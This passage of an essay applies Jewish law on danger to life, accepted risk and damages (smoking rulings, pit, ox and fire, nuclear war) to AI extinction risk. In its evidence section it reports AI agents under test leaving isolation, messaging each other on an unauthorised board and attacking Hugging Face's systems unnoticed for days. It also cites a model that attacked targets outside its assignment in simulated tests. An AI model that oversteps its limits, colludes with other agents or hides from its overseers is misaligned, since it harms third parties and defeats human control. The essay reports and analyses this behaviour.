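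Auerbach read the Chazon Ish more broadly. *Clear and Present Danger II* (Grossman 2020) reports Auerbach's view that if a disease is widespread enough, there is certainly a patient somewhere whom an autopsy could help at once, and that this is enough. On this reasoning, he required an autopsy of a child who had died within hours of a hepatitis vaccination. The vaccine was unlikely to have caused the death, but if the batch was contaminated, other children were about to receive it.

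The dispute came up during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a researcher asked Asher Weiss for permission to develop a vaccine on the Sabbath. In Grossman's account, Weiss thought that Landa and the Chatam Sofer would not have counted this as saving life, whereas the Chazon Ish would have, because most experts were nearly certain of success. Weiss still said no, because any vaccine was months away and the researcher could work an extra hour or two during the week. Avigdor Nebenzahl, a pupil of Auerbach, had allowed Sabbath work in a laboratory that ran continuously in shifts, because the staff of such a laboratory really do treat their work as an emergency.

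On Landa's view, a catastrophe from an AI system that nobody has built would not justify emergency measures. No rabbi has drawn this conclusion, but the future victims of such a system are more remote than Landa's next patient, who would at least have a disease that doctors had already seen. The Chazon Ish is less restrictive, because evidence in the present could bring a future danger within the law, so for him the important question would be whether today's AI shows any trace of the danger.

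### The voyage and the revolver

Landa asked whether a future danger overrides other laws. In the nineteenth century Jacob Ettlinger, a German rabbi, asked whether a person may expose himself to one, in a responsum that Bleich summarises (*Binyan Tzion* 137). Jewish law requires anyone who returns safely from a sea voyage or a desert crossing to thank God for rescuing him from danger, so Ettlinger wondered why it lets people set out.

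Ettlinger answered that a person must avoid an immediate danger in every case, but may accept a future danger if most people who take that risk come to no harm. A traveller who boards a ship is safe at that moment, and most ships arrive. He explained the three women in the Talmud in the same way, because intercourse does not harm them and the risk comes later, with the pregnancy.

Raskin, in *Engaging in Risky Activities*, cites later authorities for another reason, that a voyage has no single dangerous moment, only a slight risk that builds up along the way. Aish's *Will Your Cell Phone Kill You?* uses a similar distinction to explain why Maimonides banned uncovered water but merely advised against unhealthy food. One steak does a healthy person no harm, but the uncovered water may already contain poison. The article compares drinking it to Russian roulette, which few people would play even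 if only one chamber in ten thousand held a bullet. It concludes that Jewish law would probably not ban mobile phones over a possible cancer risk, because no single call is a significant threat.

Ettlinger's rule is very permissive. Read literally, it would let someone accept a 49 per cent chance of a future disaster, since most people would still avoid it. He may not have had such high risks in mind, as the voyages and pregnancies he discusses were much safer. He also does not require the traveller to have a way out, which a passenger in mid-ocean lacks.

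It is unclear which comparison fits AI. A company that starts to train a new model resembles Ettlinger's traveller, because the model does not exist yet and cannot hurt anyone on the first day. Once training is finished, the model's abilities and inclinations are fixed, though the developers may not know what they are. Releasing it is then more like drinking from a cup that a snake may have poisoned. If this is right, a developer could be permitted to start training a model but not to release it, even if the estimated risk has not changed. The line between the two stages is not perfectly sharp, because companies use their models internally before release and may expose people to the danger earlier than the public knows.

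### What the evidence about AI consists of

The estimates of extinction come mainly from surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, within a hundred years. Their median answer was 5 per cent. The question also covered outcomes in which humanity loses power without anyone dying, and the respondents had not seen the systems of 2026.

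*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports much lower figures from a tournament in which participants debated before settling on their forecasts. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent.

The Chazon Ish would give more weight to what AI systems have already done than to forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel of experts published in February 2026, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in some of them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Brief independent investigation* of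 the agents' behaviour, published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

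The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model. The institute had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block hacking, so the figure does not describe the product customers receive.

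These findings are good evidence that AI agents have left the limits people set for them, worked together while doing so, and gone undetected for days. People can no longer say that there is no present sign of loss of control. The evidence about extinction is much weaker. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to harm people or stay beyond human reach, and OpenAI contained them. To kill everyone, an AI would need the means to do it and would have to withstand every attempt to stop it. A break-in at a software company does not show that any system can do either. The figure of 700 agents may also be misleading, because if they ran on the same model, their agreement is closer to one decision repeated many times than to 700 separate decisions.

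Auerbach's ruling on the vaccinated child fits this situation better than the rulings that deal with catastrophe directly. He held that even a remote possibility that the vaccine was contaminated required an investigation, because the answer would affect the children next in line. Developers likewise have a reason to find out at once why the Hugging Face attack happened, before they give similar agents more to do.

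### Two estimates and the same tests

The survey's figure is 5 per cent, about thirteen times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. This paragraph treats both as chances that people will die. No authority has applied the tests to these numbers.

If any doubt at all is enough, both estimates count, and so would one of a millionth. If the threshold is literally one in a thousand, both count again, since they come to 50 and 3.8 in a thousand. But the sources that mention that figure were thinking of one birth, one inoculation or one pot of food, and the estimates cover most of a century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, a 5 per cent risk comes to

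1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005

a year, or about one in 2,000. The superforecasters' figure, spread over the 78 years from their tournament to 2100, comes to about one in 20,000 a year. Both are now below the threshold, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. The risk is probably not spread evenly, and a developer who is about to release an unusually capable model should ask about that release, not about an average year. For a danger to a whole country, Auerbach reportedly thought even one in 10,000 too much, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Introduction to Communal Pikuach Nefesh*.

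Auerbach's test of fear uses neither number. Most people are not running from AI, so on the simple version a catastrophe would not count as a danger even if the true risk were 5 per cent. Koffman's version relies on the conduct of the people in charge, which is mixed. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks. A commander who stops an exercise evidently thinks something is wrong, but OpenAI paused because agents had escaped a test, which is not the same as fearing extinction. Waldenberg's foolish group is also relevant, because if the people who build AI are too relaxed about it, a test based on their behaviour will repeat their mistake.

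If the legal test is whether harm is common, neither estimate comes close to meeting it. Ettlinger's rule for future dangers would also permit the risk, because even the higher estimate leaves a 95 per cent chance that the catastrophe does not happen. His rule for immediate dangers would forbid the risk on either estimate. So a researcher who believes the 5 per cent and a forecaster who believes the 0.38 per cent could agree about what Ettlinger requires, if they agree on whether the danger is immediate. Much of the public argument about AI is over the size of the probability, which seldom decides the ruling in these sources.

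### Numbers that nobody has counted

The survey figures are difficult to use at all because they cannot be checked against past cases. When the *Maggid Mishneh* wrote about one woman in a thousand, he was describing something that happens repeatedly, and anyone with enough records could have corrected him. "Five per cent" in a survey about extinction describes how strongly a person believes it will happen. The 29.2 per cent from the UK tests is a frequency, but it counts attacks in a simulation, and nobody knows how to turn it into a probability of mass death.

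The usual reply is that Jewish law relies on expert judgment all the time. The Jewish Link says that expertise matters most in deciding whether a life is at stake, and that the law gives special weight to professionals such as doctors. During the pandemic, a ruling in *ZsidoIsmeretekTara 38* told readers to disregard what their governments allowed, because the doctors agreed that crowds were still dangerous and even a slight chance of death counts. Jacob Reischer, who wrote around 1700, considered the case of a dying patient whose only medicine might kill him at once. Bleich reports that Reischer required at least two-thirds of the doctors consulted to agree, and then the local rabbi to approve.

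AI researchers are in a weaker position than those doctors. A doctor who examines a strange fever has seen other fevers, and finds out within days whether he was right. Nobody has seen an AI cause a catastrophe, and the outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late for the forecaster to learn from it. A judge must also choose between two kinds of expertise, because the specialists put the risk at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. The specialists know more about AI, but the superforecasters have better records on settled questions, mostly about other subjects. The judge cannot use Reischer's method directly either, because Reischer counted how many doctors agreed, and a median estimate of 5 per cent does not mean that one expert in twenty expects extinction.

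The reply can still hold if the judge asks less of the experts. On the Sabbath, a doctor does not have to say how likely death is, only that he cannot rule it out. Similarly, the surveys may measure the risk poorly and still be fair testimony that many people who understand the technology think a catastrophe is possible. That would establish a doubt, which is all the strictest test requires.

The Chazon Ish would probably object that this admits too many dangers. Informed people can imagine a great many disasters, and if each one counted because no expert could exclude it, ordinary law would stop working. He narrows them down by requiring a trace of the danger in the present. Researchers would therefore have to show something more specific than a probability, such as a model that resists being switched off in a test, or one that can give real help with a weapon capable of killing millions.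 Loss of control has met this requirement since July 2026, at least in a limited form. The argument about extinction still depends on how much further one thinks the same behaviour could go in a more capable system.

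## Whether the public has accepted the risk

The accepted-risk principle allows a person to enter certain dangers because the public does. Anyone who applies it to AI therefore has to show that the public has accepted the danger. Smoking is the best modern test case for what counts as acceptance. Moshe Feinstein used the principle to defend smoking in the early 1960s, when more than half of American men smoked. Most authorities now forbid it, as Jachter reports in *The Prohibition to Smoke* (2014). They rely on the same Talmud as Feinstein did, so something other than the text must have changed.

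### How rabbis came to forbid smoking

Feinstein's first responsum on smoking (*Igrot Moshe*, Yoreh De'ah 2:49) is only a few lines long. He wrote it in December 1963, a few weeks before the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. In Kurtz's (2025) translation in *Unpacking the Iggerot*, Feinstein says that smoking can make people ill and that being careful is commendable. But he will not call it forbidden, because many have trodden on this danger and God guards the simple. He adds that many great Torah scholars smoke. Even a person who avoids cigarettes may therefore hand a smoker a match without breaking the biblical ban on putting a stumbling block before the blind, which the sages applied to leading others into sin.

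In 1981 Fred Rosner, a doctor who had treated many people with lung cancer, tried to change Feinstein's mind about smoking. Feinstein explained his reasons more fully in his reply of 10 June (Choshen Mishpat 2:76). *Rabbis Condemn Smoking* (Berman, Bulka and colleagues) translates a passage in which he admits that nobody may rely on the principle in an average case of possible danger. He thought smoking was different because most smokers came to no harm, enjoyed it very much and suffered without it. He considered the chance of falling ill very small and the chance of cancer smaller still. According to Kurtz, he believed that Rosner was generalising from the patients who happened to come to him. That is a fair objection to one doctor's experience, but it does not apply to studies that follow healthy smokers as well as sick ones. Rosner remained unconvinced but accepted the ruling because Feinstein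 was his rabbi.

Eliezer Waldenberg reached the opposite conclusion (*Tzitz Eliezer* 15:39). The Rabbinical Council of America's *The Prohibition of Smoking in Halacha* (2006) summarises his reasoning. He held that the principle covers a danger only if experience shows that people come through it unharmed, and the evidence showed that smokers did not. He also quoted Israel Meir Kagan, known as the Chafetz Chaim, who in the early twentieth century scolded people in weak health for smoking against their doctors' advice. When they told him that they longed to stop but were addicted, Kagan asked who had permitted them to become addicted. Waldenberg thought that, given what medicine now knew, every smoker was in the same position as those people.

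The council dates this ruling to the Hebrew year 5742, which ran from autumn 1981 to autumn 1982. Kurtz gives 23 February 1985, but that was a Saturday, when an observant rabbi does not write, so the earlier date seems more likely. If that date is right, the two men gave opposite answers within about fifteen months. Waldenberg had some new figures from the Surgeon General, but both men had access to most of the research.

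On 30 June 2006 the Rabbinical Council of America, an organisation of Orthodox rabbis, issued its own prohibition on smoking, by a unanimous decision of its law committee. "We should have done it years ago," the council's executive vice-president, Basil Herring, told JTA, a Jewish news agency. The committee wrote that by then half of long-term smokers died early and only about a quarter of American adults still smoked. Even Jacob Ettlinger's permissive rule about future dangers no longer allowed smoking, because it requires that most people who take the risk come to no harm.

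The committee also argued that if a reader still thought the authorities were evenly divided, Isserles's instruction to be stricter about a doubtful danger would decide the matter against smoking. Taken alone, this argument would make Feinstein's 1963 permission wrong from the start, because he already knew that cigarettes might cause illness. Yet the committee says that he ruled properly on the evidence of his day. Isserles's rule therefore seems to apply only after the claim that the public has accepted the risk has weakened.

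Seymour Siegel, a former chairman of the Conservative movement's law committee, had cited the same rule in 1986. He concluded that Jewish law would prohibit cigarettes but asked leaders only to discourage smoking in places where Jews gather. *Teshuvah Concerning Smoking* (Hammer, Reisner and Schonfeld, 2020) went further and prohibited smoking and the sale and advertising of tobacco. It also prohibited e-cigarettes, except for regulated products that a smoker uses under medical supervision to quit. The committee approved the ruling on 31 August 2020 by 12 votes to 1, with 6 abstentions.

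### What had changed

Between 1963 and 2006 the evidence grew and the number of smokers fell, and the two are hard to separate because the evidence led many people to quit. A 1980 letter by Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a leading authority in Jerusalem, suggests a third factor, which is whether the public believed the evidence. He acknowledged that doctors had found cigarette smoke harmful and possibly a serious cause of disease, but he held back from forbidding smoking because their finding was not yet widely accepted. Around 2004 he signed a public statement that condemned smoking and forbade anyone to take it up, though by then the medical evidence had also grown.

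Rabbis also looked for ways to justify smoking because their communities had been doing it long before doctors understood the danger. The Rabbinical Council of America thinks rabbis would have banned cigarettes at once if someone had presented them as a new product with all their known risks. The council's ruling came forty-two years after the Surgeon General's report, when smoking was killing about 440,000 Americans a year.

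*Halachic Attitudes* forbids smoking even though it assumes that only about 1 per cent of smokers develop a fatal illness from the habit, one-fiftieth of the council's figure for early deaths. It considers even that too common for the principle to apply. So the rabbis who forbade smoking could disagree about how dangerous it was, as long as they agreed that the harm was not rare.

Feinstein died in 1986, and his followers disagree about whether later evidence would have changed his mind. Kurtz reports that Feinstein's son-in-law, Moshe Tendler, thought it would. Yitzchok Oratz, another rabbi, answers that Feinstein already had enough information in the 1980s. Two rabbis have reported opposite opinions from Feinstein's son David. If Oratz is right, more medical research might not have changed Feinstein's mind unless the public had also changed its behavior.

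### How many people, for how long, and with what knowledge

Berman and colleagues find two conditions in Feinstein's 1981 reply. The danger must be no more than possible, and most people must be willing to accept it. They argue that smoking now meets neither condition, because it damages the heart and lungs of every smoker and because so many people have quit or never started.

The Talmud refers only to "many", without giving a number. *Halachic Attitudes* suggests that acceptance may require a majority of the general public, and reports that 70 per cent of Americans and Israelis do not smoke. Berman and colleagues rely on "societal sensitivity and not absolute numbers", so millions of people can go on smoking after society has stopped accepting the risk. In 1998 Ephraim Greenblatt, a pupil of Feinstein, saw a sign that society had stopped accepting it: places that still allowed alcohol had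 banned cigarettes. Societal sensitivity is harder to measure than a majority, but it probably fits the Talmud better, since the rabbis permitted bloodletting on Fridays without counting how many people underwent it.

No ruling sets a minimum time that a habit must last, but if the habit is supposed to show that a danger is small, it must last long enough for the harm to appear. E-cigarettes became popular before anyone could study their long-term effects. Hammer and colleagues report that e-cigarettes had 7 million users by November 2018, and that a year later US health officials had recorded 2,051 lung injuries linked to vaping and 39 deaths. They also quote scientists who recall that it took decades to show that cigarettes cause lung disease. Hammer and colleagues refused to apply "God guards the simple" to any smoking product, however new.

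Spitz (2019), in *Letters to the Editor*, agreed that people who buy cigarettes in packets with health warnings can no longer claim the principle's protection, but he thought the case against e-cigarettes was less clear. His hesitation is reasonable, because e-cigarettes seem less harmful than ordinary cigarettes and may help some smokers quit.

Acceptance also depends on what people know and whether they are free to refuse. In Toras Avigdor's *Rav Avigdor Miller on Smoking*, the American rabbi Avigdor Miller says that nobody needs a special rabbinic ban, because the warning on the packet already obliges a smoker to understand the danger. Berman and colleagues add that nicotine addiction makes it hard to tell whether smokers take the risk willingly. If people cannot break a habit, continuing it is weak evidence that they accept its dangers.

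The public can also withdraw its acceptance. Some people argued that rabbis could not forbid smoking because they may not impose a decree that most of the community cannot bear. The Rabbinical Council of America replied that it was applying the existing duty to guard one's life, not making a new decree. It also pointed out that Orthodox smokers already go without cigarettes every Sabbath. A year later, in *RCA Advocates Communal and Rabbinic Policies to Combat Smoking* (2007), the Council lamented that many Orthodox Jews still smoked. The prohibition stood anyway, so a practice can lose its legal protection while many people continue it.

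### Developers who know about the danger

The Talmud warns men not to marry a woman who has lost two husbands, in case the third dies as well, but people in the time of Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian rabbi, ignored the warning. In his *Terumat ha-Deshen* (no. 211), Isserlein asked whether the verse about God protecting the simple also covers "a Torah scholar who knows and recognizes" (Yeshivat Har Etzion's translation) and whom his generation regards as distinguished. He left the question for further study, and found it difficult to permit the marriage even for an ordinary man. According to *Halachic Attitudes*, he eventually permitted it because he did not want to force widows to stay unmarried and feared that young ones might fall into sexual sin.

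No rabbi appears to have applied this responsum to AI, but its argument could easily be extended to AI companies, which have warned in public that their technology could cause human extinction. People who issue such a warning know about the danger, so they cannot rely on a verse that protects the simple. *Halachic Attitudes* reasons the same way about smokers, concluding that public warnings mean nobody can claim not to know the danger.

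Isserlein's authority is not enough to support this argument. He raised a doubt without resolving it, and he may have been thinking of the higher standards people expect of an eminent scholar. Feinstein, by contrast, took the fact that great scholars smoked as a reason to permit smoking.

A greater difficulty is that people know about most of the dangers they accept, as airline passengers know that planes crash. If knowledge alone disqualified people from relying on "many have trodden on it", the principle would hardly ever apply. The argument works only for someone who knows that a particular act carries a serious danger. A smoker who has read the packet knows this, because the warning names both the product and the diseases. So does a developer who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in the systems his company is building. A developer who puts the chance at one in a billion is more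 like the airline passenger.

Developers could answer that nobody knows, because no such catastrophe has ever happened. In Toras Avigdor's *Rav Avigdor Miller on the Foolish Smoker*, Miller defines the simple as people who are persuaded because they don't know any better. His example is the doctors of Louis XIV of France, the best in Europe, who poured melted pearls down the king's throat when he was ill because the medicine of the day recommended it. So experts may be simple too, if their whole profession is ignorant. But those doctors believed that the pearls would heal the king, and they would have had a much weaker excuse if they had announced beforehand that the pearls might kill him.

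Under this argument, honesty also seems to be a disadvantage, since a company that never mentioned extinction could still call itself simple. The Chafetz Chaim's question to the addicts suggests an answer. The Rabbinical Council of America connects the question with a Talmudic category for cases that begin in negligence and end in circumstances beyond a person's control. In such cases, the negligent person remains liable. By the same reasoning, a developer who chose not to investigate would be responsible for his ignorance.

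The inference therefore holds for developers who think the risk is substantial and for those who avoid finding out. It removes one defence, but they may have others, such as the argument that AI could save lives. Isserlein permitted the marriages for the sake of the widows, despite his doubts about who counted as simple.

### What people accept when they use AI

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. That is a smaller share than the one American adult in four who still smoked in 2006, but counting other companies' users would raise it. Many people who don't use chatbots have no internet connection or no interest, so they aren't refusing a risk the way someone who gives up smoking is. If the test is society's general attitude, the public seems to have accepted chatbots.

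Even if the public has accepted the risk of current AI systems, the Talmud's discussion of bloodletting suggests that it has not accepted the building of far more capable ones. No authority has drawn this conclusion about AI. People thought Mars made bloodletting equally dangerous on Tuesdays and Fridays, but the Talmud allowed it on Fridays, and not on Tuesdays, because the public was in the habit of doing it then. The permission covered only what people actually did. A future AI system might be much more dangerous than the one a student now uses to write an essay.

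An AI company could reply that its customers know new models come out every few months and that their subscriptions help pay for those models. This gives customers some part in the development, but it does not mean they have accepted the risks of future models, just as someone who buys a packet of cigarettes does not agree in advance to whatever the tobacco company sells next.

The public has also had little time to judge the risk. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind it several times since. Researchers could study cigarettes for decades because the product stayed much the same, but people may have used the latest AI model for only a few months.

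Most AI users know less about the danger than smokers do. The notice beside a chatbot typically warns that it can make mistakes, while a cigarette packet lists fatal diseases. Some people use AI because an employer or a school requires it, so their use is no better evidence of willingness than an addict's.

Opinion polls could help show whether people accept the risk, but asking whether they use AI, or feel excited or worried about it, is not enough. Most smokers would like to quit, according to the Rabbinical Council of America, so people can fear something and still use it every day. Pollsters would need to describe the possible catastrophe, ask whether companies should build more capable systems before anyone has resolved the danger, and include people who never use AI. The wording would also matter, because "AI that could cure diseases" and "AI that could escape human control" might describe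 the same system.

In July 2026 AI employees published a letter entitled "Pacing the Frontier". Such a letter can show that not everyone closest to the technology accepts how it is developing, much as Rosner's protest showed that a doctor could reject his own rabbi's view of smoking. But nobody chose its signatories to represent the public.

### Silence and mass adoption

Defenders of AI can reply that silence and mass adoption are the only consent any technology has ever had. Nobody held a referendum before people began to drive cars or board aircraft. Some people used the new machines, most others did not object, and the danger eventually became part of normal life. The Talmud requires nothing more formal, so critics who demand explicit consent for AI hold it to a standard that other technologies never had to meet.

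A good reason to let ordinary practice settle most questions of risk appears in *Protecting Life*, an exchange on Michael Abraham's website. A reader quotes a writer who fears that rabbis with access to statistics could turn any health advice into law, perhaps limiting cars to 30 kilometres an hour or forbidding fattening food. The writer wants a common-sense limit, such as Feinstein's reliance on what people commonly think. But the reader asks why we should guard only against what the public considers dangerous if the public is wrong. Abraham replies that common practice is one consideration, along with how great the danger is and how necessary the activity is for life.

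Tobacco is a counterexample to the claim that the public only ever consents to technologies silently. The public silently accepted smoking for generations, then withdrew much of that consent by law. Hammer and colleagues report that by June 2019, 27 American states and at least 55 countries had comprehensive laws against smoking in places such as offices, restaurants and bars. Legislatures passed these laws openly, so the public was still deciding about smoking after mass adoption.

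Silence is also hard to interpret. The sages sometimes kept quiet about a sin because they expected nobody to listen, and thought it better for people to sin in ignorance than on purpose. The Rabbinical Council of America suspects that some earlier rabbis said nothing against smoking for this reason. In 1987 Yaakov Kalish, a rabbi in Brooklyn, complained about the effect of their silence by quoting a remark from the Talmud that because the rabbis were silent, they must have approved. People who say nothing about AI may approve of it, or they may think that objecting would make no difference.

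The argument that the public has accepted the risk is strong for chatbots, because people can see how these products turn out and stop using them. Tacit consent worked badly for cigarettes, which killed millions of people, but the survivors could change their minds and then change the law. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people might still be alive and want to withdraw their consent, but have no way to do so. For a risk of that kind, the public would have to decide before developers build the system, so getting used to it afterward could not count as consent.

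## Whether a risk may be imposed on others, or on everyone

The Talmud never uses the verse "God guards the simple" to let someone endanger a stranger. In some of the cases where it relies on the verse, people risk their own lives, by eating figs in the dark or letting blood on a Friday. In the others, the danger falls within a family, as when a father has his son circumcised on a cloudy day. Feinstein came a little closer to allowing danger to a stranger when he permitted a non-smoker to hand a smoker a match, but the smoker wanted the match.

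The lack of such a case does not prove that the principle stops at the family. Anyone who drives puts pedestrians at risk, and rabbis allow driving. Perhaps this is fair because most pedestrians also travel by car or eat food that came by lorry, so they impose a similar risk on others and share in the benefits. This explanation fits advanced AI poorly. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else, and he poses no comparable danger to the people who build the systems.

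Maimonides' wording also counts against applying the principle to strangers. On one reading that Yeshivat Har Etzion offers, only the ban on endangering others comes from the Torah. The sages could then let a person risk his own life but not a stranger's. Public habit might still show that a hazard to strangers is too small to count, but it could not excuse one large enough to count.

### The duty to remove a hazard

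Maimonides extended the railing rule to every deadly hazard and made no exception for visitors who know that the roof is open. The owner must act before anyone falls. The Talmud cites Rabbi Nathan's rule against keeping a vicious dog or a rickety ladder when it discusses fines that judges in Babylonia could not collect, including one from the owner of a dog that killed lambs. The judges could still put the owner under a ban until he got rid of the danger (Bava Kamma 15b). So he had to remove the hazard even if no court could make him pay. By the same reasoning, an AI company that could never compensate the world for a catastrophe would still have to prevent one.

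Jewish law also restricts what people may sell. J. David Bleich's *Contemporary Halakhic Problems* quotes Maimonides' ban on selling idolaters weapons, iron chains, bears, lions or "any object which can cause harm to the public". A similar ban applies to selling weapons to Jewish bandits. Maimonides reasons that the seller strengthens a wrongdoer. He permits selling shields, and the Talmud permits selling weapons to "the Persians who protect us".

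No authority seems to have applied these rules to AI, but they fit systems that find weaknesses in software. Such a system can help an attacker shut down a hospital's network or help the hospital's staff repair it. A developer who followed Maimonides would have to identify the buyer before selling the system.

### Pit, ox and fire

In Exodus 21 and 22, a person must pay when an animal falls into a pit he dug, when his ox gores another, or when his fire spreads to a neighbour's field. The Sefaria study sheet *AI and Halachah* has three groups of students argue that AI is the pit, the ox or the fire. It describes the pit as under its owner's direct control, the ox as somewhat unpredictable and the fire as utterly unpredictable. It also quotes the stringency rule from Chullin 10a, but when discussing false medical information, not mass death.

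The pit is a good comparison for a hidden fault in a product, such as a medical program trained on bad records, because both harm only the people who come to them. A system that acts without supervision is more like an ox, which moves on its own and needs guarding. The owner of an ox pays half the damage the first three times it gores and the full amount after that, because by then he has had warning. Since the attack on Hugging Face, developers have had some warning of what groups of AI agents can do.

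The ox fits less well if the system gets out of its developer's control, because software can copy itself onto thousands of other people's machines. Fire is a closer comparison, since it can grow long after it has left the person who lit it. The Mishnah makes a blacksmith pay if a spark flies from under his hammer and burns something. If a camel's load of flax sticks into a shop, catches fire from the lamp and burns the building down, the camel's owner pays. If the shopkeeper had put the lamp outside, the shopkeeper pays instead. Rabbi Judah excuses a shopkeeper whose lamp was for Hanukkah, since people are supposed to put those outside.

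The camel case helps divide responsibility between a developer and a customer. A customer who gives an AI agent the passwords to a power station resembles the camel's owner, who brought flammable goods too close to someone else's lamp. If the developer releases an agent that nobody can use safely, the developer is more like the shopkeeper who left his lamp in the street.

The Talmud (Bava Kamma 22a) also records a dispute about why a person is liable for fire. Rabbi Yohanan compared fire to an arrow, so the damage counts as the act of the person who lit it. Resh Lakish compared it to property that the person owns. If an escaped AI system killed people, on Rabbi Yohanan's view its developer would be closer to having killed them personally. Fire therefore seems the best comparison for a system its developer cannot recall, and the ox for one the developer can still switch off.

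Jewish Vues' *AI, Golem and Frankenstein's Monster* starts from a more lenient position. It classes a chatbot as an inanimate object and its harm as *gerama*, indirect damage, for which an owner does not usually have to pay. Under that rule, ChatGPT's owner would owe nothing if it revealed the secret recipe for Coca-Cola. The essay avoids this result by applying Asher Weiss's ruling on a man who wrote bad cheques. Weiss followed a medieval view that courts should enforce payment for indirect damage when it is common, because otherwise Jewish law could not govern a modern economy. The essay would therefore hold owners liable for AI damage that is "typical and foreseeable".

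That solution works for leaked recipes, but human extinction can never be common and frequent, so a rule based on frequency would leave out the worst harm of all. Still, a person may not cause indirect damage just because he does not have to pay for it. The study sheet on Sefaria quotes Karo's ruling that someone who causes such damage is exempt in human courts but liable in the eyes of Heaven. It also includes a talmudic discussion of a ladder that a mongoose might climb to reach the birds in a neighbour's dovecote. Rav Tovi bar Mattana concludes that causing even indirect damage is forbidden.

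### Eight million expected deaths

So far the number of victims has made no difference. Suppose an activity gives one person a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. If everyone in the world faces the same chance, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000.

This total can describe two very different situations. If a food additive poisons one person in a thousand at random, and everyone eats it, about eight million people will almost certainly die. If an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone at once, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it kills nobody. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and the same as that of a lone traveller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning.

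Jewish law does not normally use expected deaths to decide whether a risk may be imposed on others. In a case in the Tosefta (Terumot 7:20), armed men surround a group of travellers and threaten to kill them all unless they hand over one. The travellers must refuse, even though they will all die and handing over one person would mean fewer expected deaths. The law changes if the attackers name a particular person, though authorities disagree about the conditions. The Talmud's reason in a related case, which Bleich also cites, is that nobody can know that his own life is worth more than someone else's (Sanhedrin 74a).

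These rulings forbid people to save themselves by sacrificing someone else, but they allow a developer choosing between two projects to consider how many people each one endangers.

Bleich himself gives a reason not to have a special rule for large numbers of victims. The sages taught that whoever destroys one life is considered to have destroyed an entire world. Bleich infers that every person has infinite value, so conventional and nuclear war raise essentially the same moral problem, though the number of victims magnifies it. The teaching makes more sense as a warning not to treat anyone as expendable, because if we used infinite value in calculations, a small chance of killing one pedestrian would be as bad as certain extinction, and driving would never be permissible.

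Stricter limits for larger groups also face a practical objection. A vaccine that killed one person in a million would cause about 8,000 deaths if everyone in the world took it, but doctors would still be right to recommend it against a disease that kills millions. If the permitted risk to each person shrank as the population grew, a large country might have to ban medicines that a small one could use.

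Some authorities, however, treat danger to a community differently from danger to an individual. Auerbach reportedly thought even a 1 in 10,000 risk was too high for a whole country. Avihud Schwartz, in a lesson on Jews under foreign rulers, writes that people sometimes classed good relations with the government as a matter of saving life. He says this did not always meet the tests for saving an individual's life, but it could count as saving the life of the public. Schwartz is discussing what a community may do to protect itself, so his argument does not directly limit the risks it may take.

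The difference between the food additive and the AI system suggests a better reason for a stricter standard. If the additive caused eight million scattered deaths, the survivors could find the poison and ban it, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. A stricter rule for dangers that could destroy a whole community at once would still allow the vaccine, because its 8,000 deaths would not threaten the community's existence. No authority appears to have made exactly this distinction.

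### The argument over nuclear weapons

Rabbis first had to consider a man-made danger to all humanity during the Cold War. In 1962 the American rabbi Maurice Lamm wrote about the slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". Grossman (2022) recounts in *Up and Atom* that Lamm apparently thought Jews might have to accept the risk of nuclear war to avoid Communist rule, because they could give up almost anything for peace except the Torah. Lamm hoped that nobody would ever have to make that choice.

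Immanuel Jakobovits, later the British chief rabbi, replied that a defensive war "likely to endanger the survival" of both sides, or of the human race, is never justified. He reasoned from the rule that a man may kill a robber to save his own life, but assumed that the man may not blow up the house with both of them inside. If the only alternatives were mutual destruction and surrender, Jakobovits held, a country should surrender.

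This is probably the closest thing to a ruling that nobody may gamble with humanity's survival, even for a very good cause. It does not settle the case of AI, because Jakobovits was discussing a war that would probably destroy both sides, and he assumed the choice was between total destruction and surrender. An AI developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent could deny that he faces anything like that choice. But a country under nuclear attack has a stronger excuse than most companies do, because it has an enemy to fear.

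In *Nuclear Warfare* (*Tradition*, autumn 1984), Bleich accepts that people may kill an attacker, but not if they would also kill an innocent bystander. A sixteenth-century rabbi, Shmuel Jaffe-Ashkenazi, thought a non-Jew could break any prohibition to save his own life, which would permit him to kill the bystander too. Bleich reports that many later authorities rejected this view. He concludes that self-defence could not justify the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, even if it saved soldiers' lives.

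A developer might reply that he does not intend to harm anybody, but a similar defence that Bleich considers fails when the result is certain. On the Sabbath, a person may drag a bench over a dirt floor even if it might dig a groove, which is forbidden work, because he does not intend to dig one. He may not cut off an animal's head and claim that he only wanted to feed the head to a dog, because the animal is certain to die. For the same reason, Bleich says, an army cannot call civilian deaths unintended if its attack is bound to cause them.

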